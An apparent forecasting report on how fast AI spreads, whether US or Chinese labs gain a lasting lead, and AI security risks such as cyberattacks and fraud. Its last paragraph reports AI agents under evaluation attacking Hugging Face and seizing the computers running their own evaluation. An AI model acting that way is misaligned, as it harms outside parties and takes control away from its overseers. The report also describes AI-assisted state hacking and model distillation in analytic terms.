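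The exception for self-improvement also makes the thesis hard to test. Slow change would support it, but fast change would not count against it if the cause was AI improving itself. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan did give an interviewer a nearer-term test, saying he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. People will disagree about whether the agents of 2026 meet that description, because it has no set threshold and nobody has been chosen to judge it.

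### The replies

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, says the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people want it to be true. It covers much of the same ground as Scott Alexander's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which pointed out that professionals such as doctors had begun using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval.

Bick and colleagues found that, measured from each technology's first mass-market product, people adopted generative AI at work as fast as the personal computer, and adopted it overall faster than either the PC or the internet. This is strong evidence against a long delay before people start using AI. It is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which treats early adoption and structural change as separate stages. But people do seem to use AI more deeply as they gain experience. Workers who have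 used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, and those whose jobs include a task that suits AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues think that people learn the tool once and then apply it elsewhere. If so, the 6.3% should keep rising even without new users.

Revenue is harder to dismiss as experimentation, because customers are paying. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion. Forecasters who expected slow adoption generally did not expect revenue this high. But companies can buy a lot of AI before they know whether it helps, and the sums are still small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July, which is less than 0.1% of world output. Mint cites a JPMorgan estimate that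 AI revenue must reach about $650 billion a year to justify the infrastructure that technology firms plan to build by 2030. Todd's own forecast may be too high, with a median of $225 billion for the end of this year.

Over ten years, the most important reason AI might spread faster than earlier technologies is that it can help to install itself. An agent can connect old databases, write new procedures and answer employees' questions about them, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reorganising a company takes ten years and that AI makes seven years of that work go ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 3.7 years, three of which are decisions, negotiation and retraining that AI did not speed up. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. New companies avoid most of that work because they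 have no old departments to rearrange. David noted a similar pattern with electricity, which spread first in fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway.

### What happened to output and jobs by 2026

Software is the best place to test these arguments, because AI is strongest there and few regulations stand in the way. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of 100,000 developers that AI as Normal Technology cites, found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so releases rose by about 9% with each doubling of code. Something other than writing code was limiting releases, and the 30% increase is within the 1.5-fold limit that Narayanan's estimate implies.

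Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain a trivial fix or a year's work. But there is direct evidence that review is part of the bottleneck. In coding sessions that open-source developers chose to share, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what the developers submitted. Code accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that humans wrote alone. Developers asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these volunteers may not be typical.

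Employment has so far been consistent with their account. Federal Reserve economists found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Companies seem to be hiring fewer people rather than dismissing existing staff. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers, though some firms may prefer not to tick the box. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2% said they had made them because of AI they were already using.

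The small annual effect deserves more attention than the layoffs. If the annual gap of three points lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer software engineers in 2036 than otherwise. This could happen without any mass layoffs, so a forecaster who tracks only layoffs would miss it.

Across the whole economy the effects are still hard to see. Only 2% of American firms in the Census Bureau's data reported that AI had reduced employment. The working paper found that these job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many functions and had spent money changing their operations. Once those factors were controlled for, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no difference. This fits the view that AI's effects come from reorganisation, though a correlation can't show that reorganisation caused the cuts.

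Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* expected more from AI over 2026 to 2028, forecasting that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives forecast a 2.3% rise in productivity and a 1.2% fall in employment. Yet 60% of firms expected no effect on productivity, so the average mostly reflects a minority that expected large gains. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

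This is what "AI as Normal Technology" predicts, but it does little to refute the critics, because hardly anyone had predicted large effects by 2026. The evidence is also already dated. Executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before Claude Opus 4.6 raised METR's 50% task time horizon from a few hours to about 12. Even if diffusion were fast, firms would not have reorganized around agents that were a few months old.

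### What an adoption forecast for 2036 can state

Forecasting how many people will use generative AI at all is fairly safe but not very informative. Unless people turn against the technology or governments restrict it, well over three quarters of American adults will probably use it in 2036. Many will use it without choosing to, because it will be part of other software, and pollsters may have stopped asking about it.

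The share of work hours in which people use generative AI is a more useful measure. If it grew from 6.3% at the rate at which electric motors spread through American factories, it would reach about 23% in 2036. At the rate of the past two years, it would reach roughly half. Both figures assume a ceiling of 100%, and a lower ceiling would reduce them. If AI kept saving as much time per assisted hour as it does now, it would save about 8% of all work hours in the first case and 17% in the second. If people spent all of that time producing more, productivity would grow about 0.6 or 1.5 percentage points a year faster. The first case would be a good decade for productivity growth, and the second would be among the best on record for a rich country.

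Neither case covers agents that do whole jobs with nobody present. "Hours that AI assists" can't measure their use, because there are no human hours to count. The fast forecasts get their largest effects from such agents, so a planner should treat them as a separate possibility and not as the top of this range. The range is also a poor guide to misuse, because compliance reviews don't slow adoption by criminals.

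Access to generative AI and use of any kind will rise whether diffusion is fast or slow, so tracking them for two years will help a forecaster less than one might hope. The measures in the table should separate fast from slow diffusion better. Their thresholds are judgements, set so that if recent growth simply continues, the values will fall in or near the slow column.

| Measure | Latest figure | Slow diffusion, end of 2028 | Fast diffusion, end of 2028 |
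|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours that AI assists | 6.3% | Under 10% | Over 15% |
| Work hours that AI saves | 2.2% | Under 3.5% | Over 6% |
| AI-using firms that use it in more than three functions | 43% | Under 50% | Over 65% |
| Firms reporting that AI reduced employment | 2% | Under 5% | Over 10% |
| Extra software releases when code increases eightfold | 30% | Under 50% | Over 100% |

The last row is the most direct test of the review bottleneck. If teams learn to trust agents' work without reading all of it, or agents become reliable enough to check one another, releases should start to catch up with code. If releases still lag after two more years of better models, the bottleneck probably has little to do with model capability.

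Revenue is a useful indicator of adoption only if AI companies reveal who is buying. Another doubling of revenue would be much stronger evidence of fast diffusion if it came from hospitals, insurers and builders than if it came mainly from software firms. Growth from software firms would show deeper use in the one industry where adoption is already fast. Young firms also need separate figures, because the Census Bureau's survey would count a company started in 2027 with five people and a large number of AI agents as one more small business that uses AI.

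## Being first or spreading AI widely: forecasting national advantage

Governments follow AI's progress partly because they expect it to determine which countries are strong in 2036. There are two common accounts of how it could. In one, the first country to build a sufficiently advanced system gains a lead that no other country can close. In the other, the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely and effectively, even if the best models are built elsewhere. A forecaster should watch a few laboratories over the next few years if she accepts the first account, and millions of workplaces over decades if she accepts the second.

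### Why being first might matter

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, describes how an early lead could grow. More compute lets a company train better models and run more experiments, which produce better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, the best models help build the next ones, so the company with the most compute pulls further ahead. Its government can then use each new ability before rivals have it. If a model gained a new skill at finding software flaws, Anthropic thinks a state could put it to use within weeks. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built that model first, China's government could have used it to break into American systems.

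Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if it tightened export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Both measures would also help Anthropic commercially, so its estimate needs checking against other people's estimates.

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) calls people "sprinters" if they expect the first country with AGI to gain an enduring and probably permanent advantage. He lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, as well as some national security officials. He found few sprinters in China, apart from DeepSeek.

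Whether they are right depends on how AI's abilities grow, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI. If AI improves gradually as resources increase, a country that is slightly behind has slightly worse AI and loses little by waiting. If abilities jump at some threshold, a small lead could be decisive, and the country behind has a reason to attack before its rival reaches the threshold. The paper also describes a middle case, in which AI is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in others.

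Even an abrupt threshold doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949. That 49-month lead was far longer than any in AI today, but it did not make American dominance permanent. The sprinters' best reply is that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help design better versions of itself. Their case therefore depends on this research feedback being strong and on rivals being unable to copy the results.

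### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main argument for spreading technology widely in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the large shifts in economic power came from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries after decades of adaptation. Historians often credit a country's rise instead to its early control of a profitable new industry. In Ding's view, inventing a general-purpose technology gives a country little lasting advantage, because others can adopt it too. He thinks a country's advantage depends more on how many people have the ordinary engineering skills to apply the technology, and on how well firms and universities share what they learn.

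Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first, and he credits the spread of iron machinery through many trades more than its cotton mills. France was at least as strong in science, but Britain had plenty of mechanics who could build and repair machines. In the second, Germany led in science-based industries such as synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain. American technical schools and land-grant colleges trained many mechanical engineers, who carried machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next.

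The last case is Japan in the 1980s. It was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding thinks the United States stayed ahead because it had more software engineers to put computers to work across the economy. In a 2023 article, he applied the same test to China and found that it ranked much lower on measures of spreading technology than on measures of producing it.

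Ding uses only three cases, and he chose them knowing how they ended. Skills may explain less than he claims, because America also had a growing population, cheap resources and a huge home market, while Japan had a property crash and an ageing population. "General-purpose" technologies are also easier to identify a century later than at the time.

Ding's mechanism takes decades, which is a more serious difficulty for a ten-year forecast. Even if he is right, the effect could be too small to see in 2036. His theory is also about economic power, whereas a security service can break into a foreign network even if few people in its country are skilled AI users.

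The theory also assumes that countries can obtain the technology. AI companies can refuse customers, whereas nobody could switch off a British steam engine after it was sold to France. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first. If companies often restrict their best models this way, their home country has an advantage that other countries cannot match by training more engineers.

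### Did policy really turn towards diffusion?

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a "Framework for AI Diffusion", which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it would scrap the rule. The same month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that the contest with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

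The US AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July 2025. It begins by describing a race for global dominance, but it also identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to benefiting from AI. It proposes worker training, places where firms can test AI under lighter rules, and regular assessments of how widely rival countries' security services use AI. An executive order issued the same day set up a programme to export American AI in packages of chips, models, security measures and applications.

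China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan a month later. The plan calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, with an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" to follow by 2035. The plan doesn't define exactly what the percentages measure, so these targets would make poor forecasting questions.

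This was hardly a change of direction for China. The premier had announced "AI Plus" in March 2024, and Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI. But China is still pursuing frontier AI as well. A 2017 government plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a $295 billion spending plan for AI infrastructure in 2026. That spending could serve both goals, because data centres can train new models as well as run existing ones.

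US officials adopted diffusion as a goal while still aiming to win the race. In a clip that Brookings played on a podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Most of the new policy concerns sales abroad, whereas Ding emphasises engineering skills at home. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), for example, urges the United States to become the world's default supplier before China can offer a credible alternative.

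Exports can conflict with winning the race. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) points out that Washington wants most advanced compute to stay in America but also wants other countries to build on American infrastructure. The conflict is sharpest over China. Since January 2026 Washington has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips there, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Considering such sales makes little sense if whoever has the most compute will win permanently.

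A government's own use of AI is a stricter test of its priorities than its speeches. In McGuire, Duffy and colleagues' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Horowitz expected "adoption" to be the AI word of the year, but wrote that the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting, even with proven kinds of AI. The 2025 shift was therefore real in export policy but much weaker in the American government's own use of AI.

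### How far behind is the follower?

To measure China's lag, researchers usually take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. On its capabilities index, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. These figures use public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests adding about two months, because American companies often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

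Open-weight models need a separate measure, since anyone can run them, including criminals and small states. In May, Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since the start of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in its tests of hacking tasks, was 4 to 7 months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

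A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. If the follower is L months behind and capability doubles every d months, the follower is L/d doublings behind, and the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. The table applies this to a six-month lag, using an invented starting point of 80 hours.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings behind | When the leader's AI can do an 80-hour task, the follower's can do |
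|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 40 hours |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 28 hours |
| 2 months | 3 | 10 hours |

A follower can fall further behind even as its lag in months shrinks. If the lag shrinks from six months to four while the doubling time falls from six months to two, the follower goes from one doubling behind to two. This effect may explain why the July 2026 tests by AISI and its American counterpart looked worse for China than a lag of a few months suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* rates Kimi K3, a Chinese model, significantly below the newest frontier models. Mythos Preview had raised the frontier a long way only three months earlier.

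Being three doublings behind may still matter less than how much a country uses its AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's AI assists with 10% of work hours and saves 40% of that time, while the follower's assists with 20% and saves 30%. The leader saves 4% of all work hours and the follower saves 6%. Wide use can make up for a weaker model if that model can do the job, but not if only the leader's model can, as might happen with finding a particular flaw in a power company's software. The diffusion account therefore suits productivity better, while the race account suits some kinds of cyberattack and scientific discovery.

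### The compute gap

Compute is the main reason to expect China's lag to persist. The most detailed recent evidence is Cottier and Bye's (2026) study for Epoch AI of a site in Inner Mongolia, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much computing equipment those units could cool. Moving fans and water vapour helped show which buildings were running. They estimated which chips were in each building based on what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

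The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together they have the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is around 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or between 3% and 12% counting only the uncertainty about Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

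This compares two sites, not two countries. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Horinger is less than 2% of that. IFP estimates that the leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, and these companies matter most for the frontier.

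China has plenty of electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its power boom could narrow the gap. But chips are scarcer. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei's biggest shortage now is fast memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

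These projections are fairly informative about 2028 and much less so about 2036. Huawei's main attempt to get round its older manufacturing methods, by stacking circuits, won't reach an AI chip until 2030, so its success or failure would affect more than half of the ten-year period. Politics would also affect it, because IFP expects about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, and a change in the rules or their enforcement could alter that share quickly.

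### Copying the leader

Chinese companies have a 16-fold disadvantage in compute and ought to be further behind than they are. ChinaTalk reports IFP's estimate that a gap of this size should produce a lag of about 13 months. A 16-fold gap is four doublings, so the estimate fits a frontier where effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips, doubles about every three months. If only training compute counted, growing about fourfold a year, the lag would be two years.

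IFP attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation works especially well now because, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods. A follower can train on the resulting models' answers and skip much of the expensive trial and error. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works, though matching a frontier model would take far more data.

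Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since hidden more of its models' reasoning and improved its detection, and says early evidence suggests that collection has fallen by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts that these measures will be enough for programming, where a customer can still see the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. A Chinese company can test that code automatically and train on what works.

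A follower also gains in ways other than distillation, and ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data for less, read about methods that worked, or hire people who know them. The lag is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down, so tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate the abilities China develops itself from those it gets from America. If ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13- to 14-month lag without drafting is about right, a slower United States would also leave China with less to copy.

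### The race argument after METR's report

In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which strengthened the race argument. At twice the pace, a seven-month lag represents as much progress as a fourteen-month lag did earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may also grow to as much as nine months. That could be the first sign that being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, but it could also result from the new barriers to distillation or a shortage of chips. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster would need to see whether the lag kept growing after the effect of the barriers had levelled off.

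The acceleration has also changed why people want a lead. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, cited a lead of "only six to nine months" to argue that every month matters. Amodei now argues for using the lead over China to make time for safety work, slowing frontier development only by as much as the lead allows.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the US lead would have to be for slowing down to be safe, and none had a clear answer. Without a stated number, measuring the lead can't show when that point has been reached. ChinaTalk concludes that if the United States slowed down, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, a conditional forecast that no one has tested.

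The race argument has revived, with better evidence than it had in 2025. The evidence supports the claim that a lead of a few months is worth more than it used to be. It doesn't yet show that such a lead becomes permanent, because since 2023 Chinese models have matched each level of American performance within 14 months.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' four futures for 2035

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American policy institute, draws on 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026 from CFR's members and a network of similar institutes abroad. Respondents used one slider to show how concentrated they expected the ability to build frontier AI to be in 2035, and another to show how far they expected countries to share rules for it. Together, the two scales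 define four possible worlds.

In this survey, "diffusion" means that dozens of states and other actors can build frontier models. Ding uses the word to mean the spread of AI's use through an economy. A country could be excellent at using AI even if only two companies build it, so a vote for diffusion in the survey doesn't imply support for Ding's theory.

More than 80% of respondents expected little coherence in the rules. They split on who could build frontier AI, with 54% expecting diffusion and 46% expecting two or three actors to stay in control. Most chose positions well towards one end or the other and only 10% were near the middle, so an average of the answers would describe a future that few respondents expected.

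The narrow majority for diffusion comes from the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, 57% of respondents expected concentration. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science. Brandt and Segal present the survey as a collection of expert expectations and don't treat it as a representative sample.

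The scale is also hard to apply. It runs from two or three actors to dozens, without specifying whether an "actor" is a company or a country. By Epoch AI's measure, one country leads at the frontier today, but several companies there compete for the lead. Respondents also weren't asked for probabilities, so the 54% who expect diffusion can't be read as a 54% chance of it.

Respondents' answers about what would change their minds are more useful to a planner. More than 60% said a government takeover of a leading lab or a serious accident would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. More than 65% said a major open release of a frontier model or an alliance of poorer countries to share compute would spread it. Just over half thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it. Respondents also thought an agreement between those two countries was the most likely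 route to binding rules for everyone.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes one way the spread could happen without any of these events. If investors lose confidence in expensive frontier models, countries may turn to cheaper open models that are good enough, and smaller countries could then compete. The CFR survey closed months before METR's report, so its respondents had not seen the strongest evidence for concentration.

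### Which questions to ask about 2036

The two accounts call for different forecasts, and a planner who pays for only one set has in effect chosen between them.

| If being first decides | If wide use decides |
|---|---|
| How many months, and how many doublings, separate the best American and Chinese models? | What share of work hours does AI assist in each country? |
| Has any country kept an important AI ability to itself for two years? | How many hospitals, factories and public agencies have reorganised their work around AI? |
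| How much compute do each country's leading companies have for research? | How many workers can install, check and repair AI systems? |
| Do controls on chips and on copying models still work? | Whose chips and models do most other countries use? |

The left column is easier to fill in today because there are several estimates of the lag and the compute gap. For adoption, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people in 47 countries, including China and the United States, the same questions about AI at work, but answers about use don't show how far organisations have changed what they do. Revenue is also a poor measure of adoption. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but most Chinese companies give their best models away, so their models could be widely used despite the low revenue. Pruet and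 colleagues propose tracking each country's capacity to run models of a given quality. This would help with both columns, because a country needs that capacity to put millions of agents to work, whether in laboratories or in offices.

For most economic questions about 2036, the diffusion account is the safer starting point, because followers have so far matched each advance within about a year and organisations take longer than that to change. For questions about cyberattacks or weapons research, a lead of even six months could matter, so those forecasts should include the lag at the time. Forecasts should also include a permanent lead as a less likely outcome with very large consequences. Forecasters should raise its probability if the lag passes 14 months and keeps growing, and lower it if Chinese models stay within a few months even after American companies have largely stopped the copying.

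## Forecasting the security consequences

A model that can find a flaw in a power company's software does no damage until somebody uses it to attack the company. A forecast of harm therefore has to cover a series of events: an AI gains a dangerous capability, a hostile person or state gets hold of the AI and uses it, the target's defences fail, and serious harm follows. Much of the public argument about AI and security concerns only the capability, which is the easiest step to test.

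### Multiplying the links

The chance of harm is the product of the five probabilities, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose an analyst gives every step 50%. The overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If she gives every step 90%, it is about 59%. She could describe every step as plausible in both cases, but a minister should react very differently to the two results.

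The links are seldom independent. Suppose the analyst thinks the AI of 2036 is equally likely to favour attackers or defenders. If it favours attackers, each of the five links has a probability of 90%, and if it favours defenders, each has a probability of 50%. Each link then averages 70%, and multiplying the averages gives 17%. But the probability of all five links together is 59% in the first case and 3% in the second, so the correct answer is the average of those, 31%. When one unknown cause pushes all the links the same way, multiplying averages understates the danger.

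Defenders can counter an alarming new capability because it prompts them to act. In October 2026 the British government announced £60 million for the first phase of an automated national cyber defence and £40 million for a unit to deal with uncontrolled AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Attackers also adapt, by moving to targets that are still weak. These responses make security forecasts hard to score. If officials act on a warning and no attack comes, it is hard to tell whether the warning was wrong or their actions prevented the attack.

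The number of attackers matters too. If one group has a 0.1% chance of completing a chain, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent groups will complete it. Criminals make millions of fraud attempts and some are bound to succeed, so the useful forecast is how much they will steal. For an engineered epidemic, it is whether one will happen.

### A British forecast from 2023, graded

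The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, is one of the few official forecasts old enough to check for accuracy. Officials drew on intelligence assessments as well as published research, and defined their probability terms as numerical ranges, such as 25–35% for "unlikely" and 80–90% for "highly likely".

Forecasters who looked only about 18 months ahead faced three difficulties: AI was progressing quickly, nobody agreed on how to measure it, and its abilities were so broad that the security consequences were hard to assess. A forecast for 2036 faces the same difficulties over a horizon nearly seven times as long.

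They mainly concluded that AI was more likely to amplify existing dangers than to create new ones, but that it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. They expected digital crime to be the most likely and most harmful result. They thought terrorists planning sophisticated physical attacks would still struggle to get the materials.

| Judgement about the period to 2025 | Stated probability | What happened |
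|---|---|---|
| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain (95–100%) | Yes |
| AI progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | No |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | No |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | No, but it came closer than most people expected |
| Criminals' use of AI makes fraud and scams more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Probably, but AI's share is unknown |
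| AI's threat to politics and society becomes as serious as its digital threat | None given | Apparently not |

If we take the middle of each range, the first four judgements have an average Brier score of 0.05. That is very good, but the questions were fairly easy, and the officials mainly had to say that existing trends would continue.

The British officials' judgement about hacking might have been wrong if they had written "mostly" instead of "fully". In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did most of the work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI's cyber risks largely as hypotheticals, while the 2026 edition recorded semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

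Forecasts that fraud would increase were right, but it is hard to establish how much generative AI contributed. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. Americans reported $16.6 billion of internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. But reported losses had also grown by about half in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year, so a forecaster could have predicted the later rise without considering generative AI. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance counted 12% more fraud cases in 2024, while the total stolen hardly changed. The figures don't separate frauds that needed AI from those that would have happened anyway.

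The officials seem to have overestimated the effect on elections. More than sixty countries voted in 2024, and AI was used to deceive voters in some of them. In New Hampshire, for example, calls in a cloned voice of Joe Biden urged Democrats not to vote in their primary. But Meta said AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European elections, but no evidence that they changed a result.

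In the chain's terms, the capability existed and people used it, but little measurable harm followed. A faked video competes for attention with everything else online, and most voters who see one already have a firm opinion. The lack of measurable harm so far is weaker evidence about 2036, when voters may get much of their political information by asking an AI. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a conversation with a chatbot moved opposing voters' ratings of a candidate by about four points out of 100 in the United States and about ten in Canada and Poland. Those voters had agreed to take part, and the effect on an ordinary election would be smaller. But a company or government that controlled a popular assistant could reach its users directly, without having to make anything go viral.

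The officials also wrote that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge. They were right, but this prediction could not have been proved wrong, whatever threats they had listed. Their list omitted the harm that long, intimate conversations with chatbots can do to vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death.

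### Cyberattacks: forecasts and the evidence from 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made a series of more detailed forecasts with the same scale of probabilities. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), covered two years and estimated how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack. The agency expected novices to gain most in deceiving people, for instance with convincing emails, and skilled criminals to gain only a little in writing malicious software. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI and said it would have to keep that assumption under review.

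NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. By then the agency thought it highly likely that AI would contribute most to finding and exploiting flaws in software. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. It also expected a growing divide between organisations that kept up with AI and a large number that did not.

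Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, is the best test of these forecasts so far. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs and that the publicity had conflated: finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make the program do something its owner forbids.

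To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Some of the confusion over how they compared arose because people had tested GPT-5.5 against an early version of Mythos, or had used tests that both models had nearly mastered.

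The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and anyone who searches much harder will find more flaws, even with an older tool. In curl, which is widely used and very heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantage seems to be raising fewer false alarms than older models, which saves people a lot of checking. To measure the gain in finding flaws, someone would have to test an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

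The jump matters less to a forecast for 2036 than it did to security teams in April, unless it began a steeper trend. One model's results aren't enough to tell whether it did.

Tests of whole attacks gave similarly mixed results. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was significantly better than its predecessors in simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Early users still had to direct the model and check its results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

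On that evidence, the NCSC's forecast about full automation looked sound in the spring. An incident with no human attacker has since made it hard to judge. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe how AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and ended up taking over the computers that ran their own evaluation. The NCSC had written about "threat actors", so someone scoring its forecast would have to decide whether software that was trying to do well on an evaluation counts as a threat actor.

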